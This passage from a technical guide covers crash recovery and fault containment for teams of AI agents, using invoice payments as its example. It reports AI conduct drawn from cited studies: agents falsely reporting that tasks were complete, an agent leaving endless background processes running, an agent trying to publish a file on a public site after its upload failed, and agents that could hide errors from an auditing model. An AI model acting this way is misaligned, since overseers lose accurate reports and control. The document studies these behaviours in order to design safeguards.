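Snapshots use storage too. METR, which evaluates AI models, advises users of its testing platform to delete old checkpoints, because storage grows with the number of tasks, the number of snapshots and the size of each one. AWS's *Patterns* lists another way to save space, which is to store a reference to large data instead of the data itself.

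As Zhu points out, a hash in the log can't recreate deleted data. If the invoice PDF disappears, the company can use the hash to check that a new copy from the supplier is identical, but it still has to get that copy. Files therefore need their own backups, and developers have to check what the backups leave out. For example, Hermes skips files larger than 10 MB by default, and Inspect never saves folders named ".cache".

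Records can expose private information. Crabbox saves copies of whole machines, and its developers warn that these copies may contain passwords and other credentials. Its copies of Cloudflare containers expire after 30 days, and users can't delete them sooner, so they have to replace any credential a copy may contain. Inspect encrypts its default backups, but its alternative archive format stores files unencrypted.

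Zhu's log leaves out the agents' private reasoning and stores hashes of inputs and outputs along with pointers to evidence. This exposes less information. The harness can still rebuild the state of the task, but not an agent's full context.

The log also needs protection from the agents, because an agent that could edit it could hide a mistake or invent an approval. Zhu's design therefore lets no agent change or delete entries. A common way to make tampering detectable is to put a hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain. Somebody who controlled the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company should keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere. These measures don't correct entries that were wrong when they were written, so the reader's 9,400 would still be in the log.

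Code may change between the crash and the recovery, especially if a run waits several days for approval. Van Dongen describes a fraud tool that first scores payments from 0 to 10 and, after an update, from 0 to 100. A recorded score of 10 meant the highest level of suspicion, but an agent that resumes after the update may think the payment is fairly safe. Nothing crashes, because 10 is a valid score in both versions.

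Strict replay in ActiveGraph should catch this change if the developers updated the tool's description, because ActiveGraph hashes the description as part of the request. In the default mode, the changed description could trigger a new model call that still uses the old score of 10, which is the mistake in van Dongen's example. Restate avoids the problem by finishing each run on the code version that started it. A harness that must move a run to new code should record each result with the tool's version and scale, so that ordinary code can convert the old score or rerun the tool.

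## Actions that a restart cannot take back

Suppose the payer instructs the bank to pay an invoice, the bank pays it, and the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. The harness can restore every agent and file to its state before the payment, but the supplier still has the money. A payment is an external effect, meaning a change outside the recovery boundary, so recovery has to start by finding out whether the payment happened.

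### Recording first or acting first

The harness has to make the payment and record it, and it can crash between the two steps. If it pays first, the restored team finds no record of the payment and pays again. If it records the payment first, the restored team takes the payment as already made and never sends it.

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu and colleagues tested both acting before recording the action and recording it before acting, in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages, or created and changed online resources. They caused a failure between the two steps and resumed from the latest checkpoint. Acting first led to a repeated or missing action in 90 workflows, and recording first did so in 93. Because the failure always came at the worst possible moment, the test shows that neither order prevents these errors, but not how often a real crash would cause them.

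Logging the payment as "requested, outcome unknown" before sending it avoids a false record, but after a restart the harness still has to check whether the payment went through or ensure that a retry cannot pay twice.

### Five faults after a correct restore

Wu and colleagues also looked for faults that remain when a system restores exactly what it saved. They ran 347 benchmark tasks on each of five systems (LangGraph, CrewAI, Hermes, Cline and E2B), for a total of 1,735 runs, and restored one randomly chosen checkpoint from each run. A run could have more than one of these faults.

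| What goes wrong | Example | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint leaves out state that the team needs | An invoice's "checked" mark comes back, but the invoice file comes from an older copy | 67.2% |
| The checkpoint combines parts from different moments | The test results date from after a code fix, and the code from before it | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed since the checkpoint | A restored mailing list includes someone who has since left the company | 11.4% |
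| The rerun takes a different path | A repeated random test misses a defect that the first test found | 67.7% |
| An outside effect has no record | The team pays an invoice that it has already paid | 2.3% |

These figures count every run in which the difference could have changed the task's result, whether or not it did. The rates depend on what each system saves. E2B, which saves the whole sandbox, had neither of the first two faults. All 489 cases of the second fault came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversation to different points. That fault affected 70% of their runs.

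The 2.3% rate for unrecorded effects is weak evidence about business use. Most of the benchmark tasks involved local files, databases or simulated environments, so few runs had any lasting outside effect that could go unrecorded. Agents in an accounts department would produce such effects routinely.

Unrecorded effects can do harm even when repeating the action looks harmless. For example, an agent might request a new cloud credential and crash before recording it. The restored agent then requests another and uses that one. The first credential still works, but nobody knows it exists, so nobody will revoke it.

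### Idempotency keys

With an idempotency key, the harness can repeat a request without repeating its effect:

1. The harness creates a key for the payment and logs it before the first attempt.
2. It sends the key with the request.
3. If no reply arrives, it sends the request again with the same key.
4. The bank looks up the key. If it has already made the payment, it returns the original result and doesn't pay again.

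*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how much keys help. The study covered 25,930 runs with nine recent models and six simulated services, including billing, email and a database. Li counted duplicates from the services' records, not from the agents' reports. At first, only billing and one social media platform accepted keys. Li then made keys available for every action that was unsafe to repeat. The table combines results from four models, one of them considerably weaker than the rest.

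| What happened to the first request | Duplicates with keys on few services | Duplicates with keys everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 61% | 9% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

When keys were available, the agents used them in 98% of runs. None of the 432 retries of requests still in progress caused a duplicate when the agent reused the original key. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1". Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any other key the model supplies.

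The choice of key matters because a restored agent may word its request differently. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's content and the time period. This works while the harness repeats one stored request, but the key can change if the agent rewrites the request, a new agent takes over or the next time period begins.

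Random keys have a similar problem if the agent generates them. In the *ACRFence* experiments, an agent created a random reference for each bank transfer, which the simulated bank used to detect duplicates. When the agent was restored to a point just before the transfer, it created a new reference. The bank paid twice in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Always choosing the most probable token doesn't fully prevent this, because rounding differences in the hardware can still change the generated text.

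A key is safer when it is based on the purpose of the action. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes tools that compute keys only from selected fields of the request. *Mnemosyne* (2026) describes a system that ties each payment to the debt it settles. If an agent tries to pay the same hotel deposit again under a new key, the system rejects the second payment or sends it for review.

The harness could build the key for the invoice payment from the invoice number in its own records. The key should not include the amount. If it did, a corrected instruction for 4,900 would count as a new payment, and the supplier would receive 14,300 in total. If the key leaves out the amount, a service that follows the payment company Stripe's rules would reject the corrected instruction because it reuses an old key with different details. That rejection prevents a second payment and alerts the harness to the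 mismatch. If the company pays an invoice in instalments, each instalment needs its own key.

Idempotency keys expire. *The Defect Is in the Arithmetic Between the Files* (2026) notes that a draft internet standard lets each service decide how long to keep them, so the longest possible delay between two attempts has to be shorter than that period. The tools in *Agent-First Tool API* keep keys for 24 hours by default, so a payment sent on Friday and retried on Monday could go out twice. Once a key may have expired, the harness should check with the service whether the first attempt succeeded instead of retrying.

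Automatic retries are dangerous for actions without keys. In Li's tests, the share of runs that finished without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50% when software resent failed requests before the model saw the error.

### Asking what happened before trying again

If a service doesn't accept keys, the harness can look for the action in the service's records. This is part of reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of records and resolving the differences. In the check that Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues describe, the harness records success if the action happened, retries if it didn't, and waits and checks again if the result is unclear.

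The check has to cover important details, such as the amount, because a service may have created a payment record without filling them in. The published method returns "failure" if the answer is still unclear when the attempts run out. For a payment, the harness should return "unknown" instead, because an agent that reads "failure" may start the payment again.

Checking before a retry works well when the service finished the action and only the reply got lost. In that case, the six frontier models in Li's study caused duplicates in 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked first. When the request was still in progress, the same models caused duplicates in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then the first request also went through.

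Li proves that checking for an existing payment before resending a request can't guarantee exactly one payment unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take. After a timeout, the agent can't tell a lost request from a slow one, because neither has produced a payment yet. To make sure the payment happens even if the request was lost, the agent must eventually resend it. If the first request was slow enough to arrive after the agent resends, it causes a second payment.

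Waiting before the check helps when the maximum delay is short. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait gave the correct result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, 84% of runs with a one-hour wait succeeded, and runs took about 50 simulated minutes on average. When the harness attached keys automatically, 94% of runs succeeded, and runs took 1.5 minutes.

An out-of-date check can be worse than no check. Among the frontier models, duplicates were less common on services that offered no way to check (13%) than on services that did (28% to 31%). Agents that couldn't check usually asked a human operator, who always had the right answer in this simulation. Telling an agent that the harness will check for it can also make the agent less careful. When one harness added a note that it would check before any repeated action, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator less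 often, and its duplicates on requests still in progress rose from 50% to 71%.

The agents' reports are poor evidence that a payment happened only once. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported that it had completed the task. The company should have ordinary code compare its bank statement with its invoices, even when no agent has reported a problem.

### Reusing recorded effects

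The *ACRFence* design puts a separate program between the agent and its tools to log each irreversible action, including the tool, the details of the request and the branch of work it belongs to. When a restored agent repeats a request, the design returns the recorded response, but it requires a new branch if the request has changed. Differences in reference numbers and times don't count as a change.

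Returning logged responses to repeated calls could prevent some duplicates on services without idempotency keys, but only if the log survives the restore and every tool call goes through it. If the bank's confirmation never arrived, the log contains only the request, and the harness still has to query the bank. The researchers demonstrated the duplicate payments in experiments but had not yet built this remedy.

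The log can also show that an agent has already used a one-time approval. A restored agent may still have the approval in its context but no record of using it. In two trials, a simulated service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again. A service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

Starting a new branch doesn't reverse actions taken on the old one. If the team paid 9,400 on the old branch and pays 4,900 on the new one, both payments stand.

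### Compensation and sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, developed compensation for database transactions that could run for hours or days and block other work in the meantime. A saga divides the long transaction into smaller ones, T₁ to Tₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. Every step that might need reversing has a compensating transaction, C. The system guarantees one of two sequences:

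T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ

or

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Either the whole saga succeeds, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Compensation offsets a step's effect without necessarily restoring the earlier state. For example, if a step booked a seat on a flight, the system compensates by subtracting one from the current number of bookings. It can't restore the old number, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since.

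The system can also recover forward by completing the missing steps, which may be better when most of the work is done. Whether it completes steps or reverses them, it needs code that survives the crash. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest saving the compensating transaction in the database before the step it reverses takes effect. A harness for agents could likewise save the refund procedure before it makes a payment, so that it doesn't rely on a model to devise one after a failure.

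*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of agents. The system records each operation's inputs and outputs, how to reverse it, what the reversal requires, and which operations depend on it. After a failure, the system uses these dependencies to work out what to reverse and in what order. If a flight booking fails, for example, the system cancels the associated hotel and train bookings. Separate agents with small contexts check important decisions, because the planning agent may miss its own mistakes.

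Chang and Geng say that compensation restores the original state. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 1987 paper, and full restoration is often impossible outside a database. For example, a hotel may charge a cancellation fee. Their test problems include planning a Thanksgiving dinner and a wedding, so the tests give little evidence about whether real services would accept the cancellations.

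To compensate for the invoice, the company must first confirm that 9,400 left its account, then ask the supplier to return 4,500 or credit it towards the next invoice. An automatic refund needs its own idempotency key, because its confirmation could also get lost. If the supplier refuses, the harness must pass the problem to a person.

### Holding effects back

The harness can avoid some compensation by delaying the action. The agent writes the intended payment to an outbox, a stored list of pending actions. Ordinary code compares the payment with the purchase order and sends the payment only if the two match. Before the payment is sent, a restart can discard it without contacting the bank.

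Mraz and colleagues give the example of several agents changing different parts of a program. The system keeps their changes local until the combined program passes its tests, then publishes them for review. Mraz and colleagues also propose that outside services accept provisional actions, which take effect only when confirmed. A hotel could hold a room and release it if no confirmation arrives by a deadline.

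Even a payment that has passed its check needs an idempotency key, because the bank's reply could still get lost.

### Which remedy suits which action

Most actions need more than one remedy.

| Action | Before it takes effect | If the outcome is unknown | If it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Compare the amount and supplier with the purchase order | Retry with the same key, or query the bank | Request a refund or credit |
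| Email | Hold it in an outbox and check the recipient, text and attachments | Search the sent folder after any delay in updating, then ask a person if it is still unclear | Send a correction |
| Database write | Check the new values and save the key in the same transaction | Retry with the same key | Make a compensating change that allows for later updates |
| Published file | Check it in a private location | Compare the public file's hash with the intended version | Withdraw or replace it |

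For a database write, the key and the change have to succeed or fail together, so they belong in one transaction. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that saved an event, lost the database's confirmation and reported an error. Because the system completed its record of the key in a separate transaction, a retry could have saved the same event twice. Some writes, such as setting an invoice's status to "paid", need no key because repeating them changes nothing. Adding 4,900 to a running total does need one, because the total grows each time.

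Email is harder because many mail services don't accept keys. If it's unclear whether an email was sent, the best response depends on the message. A duplicate meeting reminder does little harm, so resending it may be better than leaving someone uninformed, but a duplicate payment request could lead a customer to pay twice.

### What nobody can repair

Some actions, such as deleting the only copy of a file, have no adequate compensation. If an agent emails one supplier's bank details to another, the company can apologise and ask the recipient to delete the message, but the recipient has already seen the details. Withdrawing a published file doesn't remove copies that people have downloaded. After disclosures like these, recovery can only limit further harm, for example by replacing an exposed password or warning the people affected.

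The harness has to run checks before these actions, because it can't rely on the model to be more careful when the stakes are higher. In Li's study, after an unclear error, agents repeated irreversible actions, such as sending emails, without checking in 9.6% of runs, compared with 6.3% for reversible ones. The difference could be due to chance, but the results show no sign of extra caution.

Mraz and colleagues propose labelling every operation to show whether it only reads data, is safe to repeat or can be reversed, and what action reverses it. The Model Context Protocol already has some such labels, but they are only advisory. A cautious harness would treat an unlabelled tool as irreversible and hold its requests in the outbox. For an email, ordinary code can compare the recipient with an approved list and search the text and attachments for account numbers. Code can't reliably judge whether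 a contract is confidential, so an email containing one should wait for someone authorized to release it.

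## Circuit breakers that stop a fault from spreading

After the company holds back one wrong payment, the invoice reader can still misread the next invoice. The company can prevent this by putting a circuit breaker between the reader and the agents that call it, so that the reader gets no more work after too many failures. In 2024, Zou and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated training method, which interrupts the internal activity that leads a language model to produce harmful output.

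### Closed, open and half-open

Programmers often put a call to another computer inside a loop that retries at once if the call fails. Nygard argues in *Failure Comes in Flavors* that this rarely helps, because a problem with a remote machine or network tends to last for minutes or hours, so the next attempt usually fails too. Retrying also ties up the caller's resources and sends more traffic to the struggling service.

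Nygard's breaker has three states. While it is closed, calls pass through and the breaker counts failures. When the count reaches a threshold, the breaker opens, or trips, and callers get an error immediately. After a wait, it becomes half-open and lets one trial call through.

```
closed:     make the call
              success: failures = 0
              failure: failures = failures + 1
                       if failures = threshold, open
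open:       refuse the call
              once the waiting time has passed, go half-open
half-open:  make one trial call
              success: failures = 0, close
              failure: open, and start the wait again
```

*Circuit Breaker* (Fowler, 2014) gives working code for this version, with a threshold of five failures in a row. Because each success resets the count, the breaker trips quickly in a complete outage but slowly in a partial one. If a component fails 40% of its calls at random, the breaker takes about 161 calls on average to trip. The version in Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern* counts failures within a period of time instead, so it can still trip at a high failure rate despite occasional successes.

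### Choosing a threshold

Suppose the breaker looks at batches of 20 calls and trips if at least five have failed. If each call fails independently with probability p, the chance of a trip is

P(trip) = 1 − Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(20, k) pᵏ(1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ.

A healthy component with a 5% error rate trips the breaker in 0.26% of batches. A component that fails 20% of the time trips it in only 37% of batches, and one that fails 40% of the time trips it in 95%. Even 0.26% can be a nuisance, because a breaker that judges a new batch every minute would cut off a healthy component about four times a day.

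Real failures are rarely independent. A component with the same 5% average might work perfectly 95% of the time and fail completely the other 5%. The breaker would then trip, correctly, in about 5% of batches. Clustered failures do more harm when they all come from a single task. An agent that tries one unreadable invoice five times could trip the breaker and block every other invoice. Counting at most one failure per invoice would prevent this.

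Choosing how many trial calls to require involves a similar trade-off. A component that still fails 40% of the time has a 60% chance of passing one trial, so Microsoft's version of the breaker closes only after several successes in a row. Requiring five lowers that chance to 8%, but a healthy component with a 5% error rate would then pass only 77% of the time.

### How much to cut off

Brooker (2022), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, argues in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* that a breaker can turn a partial failure into a complete one. In Brooker's example, a database stores names from A to H on one machine and the rest on two others. If the first machine is overloaded and a breaker for the whole database opens, it also blocks access to Jane's and Tracy's records, which are on the working machines. If the breaker stays closed, it doesn't help anyone. The caller usually can't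 block only the requests meant for the overloaded machine, because it has no information about how the database divides its data.

The invoice team has the same problem if the reader misreads only one supplier's layout, because a breaker on the reader would stop payments to every supplier. The company could use a separate breaker for each supplier, since the harness can record which supplier sent each invoice. But a supplier that sends two invoices a month would take ten months to fill a batch of 20. For rare, expensive errors, sending the supplier's next invoice to a clerk after a single mismatch makes more sense than waiting for a statistical threshold.

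### Signals for agents that return no error

The reader returned no error code when it wrote 9,400, so an ordinary breaker would have counted the call as a success, and Fowler's version would have reset its failure count. *OrchestraBench* (2026) reports that such failures are common in teams of agents because a task sent to the wrong agent still produces a plausible answer. A harness therefore needs other signals, though none of them catches every failure.

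| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical calls | An agent stuck on one action | Loops in which the wording changes slightly each time |
| Spending | Fast loops and teams that grow too large | Slow loops, and costly mistakes that take few model calls |
| Message rate | Agents that keep prompting each other to reply | A false claim that spreads in a single message |
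| Rejected outputs | Wrong answers that a check detects | Errors that the check shares, as when the checker reads only the summary |
| Failed known-answer tests | A general decline, such as after a model update | Errors on cases unlike the tests |

Some of these signals also trip the breaker when an agent is working correctly. An agent waiting for a long job may have good reason to repeat the same status request many times, so the harness should exempt such requests or give them a higher limit.

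In a known-answer test, the harness gives an agent a task for which the harness already has the correct result. Zhu proposes that supervising agents also plant known defects to test whether workers catch them. A few tests can easily miss an occasional error. An agent that misreads 10% of invoices has a 59% chance of passing five tests, and it takes 22 tests to bring that chance below 10%.

*AgentForesight* (2026) describes another option, a model trained to audit a team's work as it happens. The auditor reads the team's record after every step and either lets the team continue or raises an alarm. That alarm could trip a breaker on wrong content before the team finishes. But the paper warns that agents whose training overlaps with the auditor's signals could learn to hide decisive errors behind steps that look sound. It recommends using the auditor alongside other evidence and updating it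 as the agents change.

### Runaway loops and spending ceilings

Loops are the easiest agent fault to stop with a fixed limit, but some programs have no effective limit. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 potentially endless loops in 47 of them. The most common kinds were retries without a limit (17), repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents (14). Of the 68 loops, 65 could run up charges for model calls.

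In an example assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty answer, the program adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the context and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of calls. The context grows with each call, so the total text sent rises faster than the number of calls. If each call adds 500 tokens, 100 calls send about 2.5 million tokens in total and 200 calls send about 10 million.

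Hou and colleagues found these loops by analysing code, so they know how many programs could loop but not how many did or what it cost. They also found seven loops that their tool missed. Most agent frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers may leave them out or set them on a part of the program that doesn't contain the loop. Hou and colleagues recommend a turn limit for every run, caps and timeouts on retries, and a maximum size for the message history.

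In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a researcher deliberately created a loop by telling two agents in a shared chat to answer each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, or fewer than 300 an hour. During it, the agents began designing a protocol for coordinating their work, which nobody had requested. Few limits on spending or message rate would trip at that pace, but a limit on total turns or an expiry date for the task would have ended the exchange.

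The same study shows why counting model calls isn't enough. When a researcher asked one agent to keep updating and monitoring a file, the agent started two background programs that would run forever, then reported that the setup was complete. Both programs could run without the model, so a breaker on model calls would have had nothing to count, and opening it wouldn't have stopped them.

A spending ceiling stops work once a task has used a fixed amount of money or tokens. Zhu's design sets ceilings for each task, each group of agents and the whole organisation. The group ceiling matters because agents can start other agents. If an agent starts ten helpers and each gets a fresh budget, the task can cost about eleven times its intended limit, so helpers should draw on the original budget. The harness should also reserve the maximum cost of each call before making it. Otherwise, twenty agents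 could check the balance at the same time, each see enough for one more call, and together overspend.

An ordinary breaker's waiting time doesn't suit a spending ceiling. Waiting can give an overloaded service time to recover, but a task that has used its budget needs a new decision about whether it is worth more money.

### Retry storms and separate resources

In a retry storm, many callers respond to a failure by trying again, and the extra traffic prolongs the failure. Brooker argues that retries mostly make things worse in large systems, because overload often triggers them. Teams of agents can multiply the traffic because several layers may retry independently. If the orchestrator, the agent and the tool's own software each make up to three attempts, one request can turn into 27 calls.

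AWS's *Agent monitoring, management and recovery* recommends that the harness first classify each failure and retry only temporary ones, using exponential backoff with jitter. The wait might double from one second to two, four and eight, with random variation so that agents that failed together don't all retry at once. AWS also recommends a retry budget, which limits the total number of retries. If retries are capped at a tenth of the number of first attempts, they can raise traffic by at most 10% during an outage.

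Nygard pairs the circuit breaker with the bulkhead, named after the walls that divide a ship's hull so that one leak doesn't sink it. Suppose the invoice team and a customer-service team share an account that allows 1,000 model calls a minute. A loop in the invoice team could use the whole allowance and leave customers without answers. Giving each team its own limit of 500 prevents this, but one team may then run short while the other has calls to spare. Nygard therefore treats the division as both an economic and a technical decision.

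Separate allowances don't help if the model provider has an outage. They also don't stop two teams that use the same model from making the same mistake.

### Blocking the agents downstream

A breaker between agents can also block agents that depend on a failed one. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes such a rule for financial companies. It uses a graph with an arrow from each agent to every agent that uses its output. When an agent fails a behavioural test, the harness blocks all its descendants, meaning every agent reachable from it along the arrows. Unlike lineage quarantine, which holds back suspect items, this rule stops whole agents, including any unrelated work they are doing.

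The paper illustrates the rule with 17 imaginary agents. When the researchers made the agent that directs trades fail, the rule blocked six others, two that used its output directly and four further downstream, and left ten running. The example used no language model, and the number blocked follows from the rule and the graph the researchers drew. It therefore gives no evidence about how real failures spread or how well blocking contains them.

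It also shows a danger that the paper doesn't discuss. The six blocked agents include one that monitors limits on trading positions and another that sends alerts when a limit is broken. The rule blocked the alerting agent even though it had a second, healthy source of information. Stopping these agents makes sense if their data is corrupt, but the company would then need another way to watch its positions.

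The rule is harder to apply to a team with an orchestrator. The invoice orchestrator receives the reader's summary and then assigns work to everyone else, so every other agent is a descendant of the reader. Blocking them all would stop the email agent, which has never seen the invoice. The arrows between the reader and orchestrator also form a circle, which the method doesn't allow. Narayanan and Nagaraj handle circles by treating an agent as a separate copy in each round of work. That makes the graph valid, but every agent that receives a later assignment still counts as a descendant. A narrower rule would block only agents that received the bad summary or something made from it.

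### Slowing a market of agents

When agents work for different owners and trade services with one another, no single company can draw the whole graph. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes circuit breakers for such markets. Possible triggers include a sudden rise in transactions, one group of agents taking an unusual share of the resources, and a rapid increase in new tools. The response would start locally, with higher transaction costs or limits on how often certain agents can act. In a severe case, the market would pause all non-essential activity until its overseers had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

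Nobody has tested this proposal, but stock exchanges have long used trading halts, with mixed results. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index moved by 5% and a closure for the rest of the day at 7%. The market hit both limits on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities then suspended the scheme. China's securities regulator blamed part of the selling on a "magnet effect", in which investors who fear being shut out hurry to trade as prices approach a limit. It is hard to tell how much of that selling would have happened anyway.

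Trading halts in the US have a better record. Markets there halted four times in March 2020, and an industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The US limits are further apart, at 7%, 13% and 20%, which may give traders less reason to rush to sell after the first halt.

Agents could also produce a magnet effect if they could predict a pause, for example by sending all their pending payments just before it. Tomašev and colleagues recommend withholding details of the monitoring system from agents to make it harder to game. Gradually slowing agents down or charging them more may also reduce the incentive to rush, since they can still act after the limit. Evidence from human traders can't establish how agents would respond.

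### False trips and unfinished work

No published trial appears to have compared teams of agents with and without circuit breakers, so there are no good estimates of how often breakers prevent harm or stop sound work. Shapira and colleagues describe one false alarm. Before their deliberate test, two agents seemed to be replying to each other endlessly, and their owner shut one of them down. It was later found that a person had been prompting them every few messages. A record of who sent each message would have shown this before the shutdown.

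A poorly calibrated threshold can cause constant false trips. Narayanan and Nagaraj propose a monitor that compares an agent's recent written reasoning with approved examples. In a simulation with artificial data, a common way of setting the threshold caused the monitor to flag about 90% of healthy agents in the highest risk class, when the target was 5%. The threshold was set by comparing two samples of 250 examples each, but the monitor compared 500 approved examples with only 100 recent ones. The threshold didn't account for the smaller sample varying more by chance. Matching the sample sizes fixed the problem in the simulation.

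Their design also separates a warning from a trip. If the difference is above the threshold but no more than 1.5 times the threshold, a person reviews the agent while it continues to work. A larger difference blocks the agent and its descendants, and so does a warning that isn't resolved by a deadline, which is two days for agents in the highest risk class. Small false alarms therefore disrupt less work, but an agent with a real fault can continue during the review. For the payer, the harness could hold new payments in the outbox until the review is over.

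A circuit breaker can leave work half done even when it trips correctly. If it opens just after the paying agent sends a payment, the agent may be unable to ask the bank whether the payment went through. The harness should use separate breakers for new payments, status checks and refunds, so that blocking new payments doesn't stop the agent from checking or refunding earlier ones. If the bank's whole service is down, the status checks have to wait.

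Callers also need a plan for refused calls. Nygard advises putting critical work in a queue, and Fowler notes that a less critical feature might use older data for a while. An agent whose call is refused may look for another way to finish its task, such as a different payment tool. The breaker should therefore cover every route to the same action and return a message that the work is queued and no alternative is allowed. When the breaker closes, the harness should release the queue gradually, because sending everything at once could overload the service again.

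### Who may reset a breaker

An ordinary breaker resets itself after a successful trial call, and Fowler adds that operations staff should be able to trip or reset it by hand. Automatic resets suit timeouts and overloaded services, which often recover with time, but waiting doesn't fix an agent that gives wrong answers. If the reader agent misinterprets a supplier's layout, it will still do so an hour later. Narayanan and Nagaraj require a blocked agent to pass its full set of behavioural tests again before it returns to work.

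An agent shouldn't be able to reset the breaker that cuts it off, because it could misjudge the problem as solved and restart the fault. In Zhu's design, the monitoring agent can halt a task but can't order repairs, so a false alarm can delay work without giving that agent control over what happens next.

The invoice reader's trial should use old invoices from the same supplier with known amounts, because a trial with a real payment could repeat the harm. If a replacement reader passes, ordinary code can reopen the queue for that supplier. If it fails, the breaker stays open and a clerk reads the invoices.

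## Passing a problem upward

While the breaker for a supplier stays open, that supplier's invoices go to a clerk. This is a form of escalation, or passing a problem upward. Escalating too late lets a fault do more damage, but too many escalations wear out the people who have to answer them.

### A ladder that can't skip a rung

An escalation ladder is a fixed order of responses, starting with the least disruptive. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (Wei, 2026) proposes one for agents that follow a plan with separate steps. Wei surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found that those running a simple loop commonly had no formal limit on recovery attempts. Some agents repeated a failing approach endlessly, while others abandoned a sound plan after a temporary error.

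The ladder has three levels:

1. Retry runs the same step again. It is meant for passing errors such as timeouts.
2. Patch changes the step's configuration. It is meant for authentication errors and for outputs that fail a check.
3. Replan produces a new version of the whole plan. It is meant for missing dependencies and badly structured plans.

A model can diagnose the failure, but ordinary code enforces the order of retry, patch and new plan. Each step is marked "pristine", "retried" or "patched". The code rejects a patch for a step that hasn't been retried, and it rejects a new plan until every failed step is marked "patched".

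Time limits keep the escalation ladder from running forever. A step with a time limit of τ and b allowed retries runs for at most τ(b + 1), so a reader with a 30-second limit and two retries finishes or fails within 90 seconds. Wei proves that a plan always ends if every step and every wait for a person has such a limit. The proof covers only one version of the plan, so a harness also needs a limit on replans. No experiments have tested the design yet.

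The fixed order wastes effort on errors that are certain to recur. If the payer lacks permission to use an account, the code still requires a retry before it allows a patch. If the plan left out the purchase order, the harness has to retry the checker and then patch it before it can add the missing step. This usually adds only a few model calls, which may be worthwhile to prevent needless replans.

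The ladder has a more serious problem when a retry can do harm. If the bank's reply to a payment request is lost, the failure looks like a timeout, so the first response is a retry, which may pay the supplier twice. Wei proposes tighter retry limits for steps that write, delete or notify, but a payment without an idempotency key could not safely be retried at all.

An agent can also cause harm by trying a different route after the first one fails. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated reviewer blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

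Slow escalation can also let an error repeat. If a payment agent sends a wrong payment every ten seconds and escalation takes three minutes to reach a person, 18 more go out. In such cases the harness should stop the action first and diagnose the error afterwards.

### Choosing a route by the error and the stakes

Zhu routes errors by kind, so an error that is certain to recur goes upward without a retry. The authority needed for a decision then depends on how reversible the decision is and how much it could affect. The last column applies Zhu's four classes to the invoice team.

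| Class | Typical decision | Who decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Routine, reversible, limited reach | The agent, under a rule approved in advance | Read a PDF again |
| Normal | Important but reversible | A reviewer with authority over that decision | Correct the checker's brief |
| Major | Hard to reverse or wide reach | A reviewer plus an independent second approval or a person | Pay an unusually large invoice |
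| Emergency | Containing or recovering from an incident | Someone with emergency powers set in advance, followed by a review | Freeze all outgoing payments |

This avoids pointless retries, but it depends on the harness classifying the error correctly. A harness could combine the two designs by using Wei's ladder for reversible steps and going straight to a reviewer or a person for the rest. Each organisation would have to set its own boundaries between the classes.

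### What the handoff has to carry

A handoff in Zhu's design contains a claim, evidence, a level of confidence and the cost so far. For recovery, it also needs a deadline and a record of what the team has tried and which actions have already taken effect. Without that record, the person who takes over may repeat a failed remedy or a payment that has already been made.

Suppose the harness discovers the wrong amount just after the payer has instructed the bank. The finance manager could receive this:

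| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Invoice 118 is probably for 4,900, but the payer told the bank to pay 9,400 |
| Evidence | Links to the PDF, the purchase order, and the log entries for the reading, approval and payment |
| Uncertainty | The scan is blurred. A fresh reader got 4,900, which matches the purchase order, but nobody has asked the supplier |
| Already tried | One fresh reading. No cancellation and no second payment |
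| Already in effect | The bank accepted the instruction at 14:02 and will pay at 16:00 |
| Decision and deadline | Cancel the instruction? The bank accepts cancellations until 15:50 |
| If nobody answers | The harness cancels at 15:45 and holds the invoice |

The evidence is links to the originals because an agent's summary caused the problem. The manager also needs to see what an action will do, which many approval requests don't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that uninformative approval requests contributed to 31. One request showed only the command `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but can run any code in the script. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) suggests that previewing an action's effects would lead to closer review, though this is still a hypothesis.

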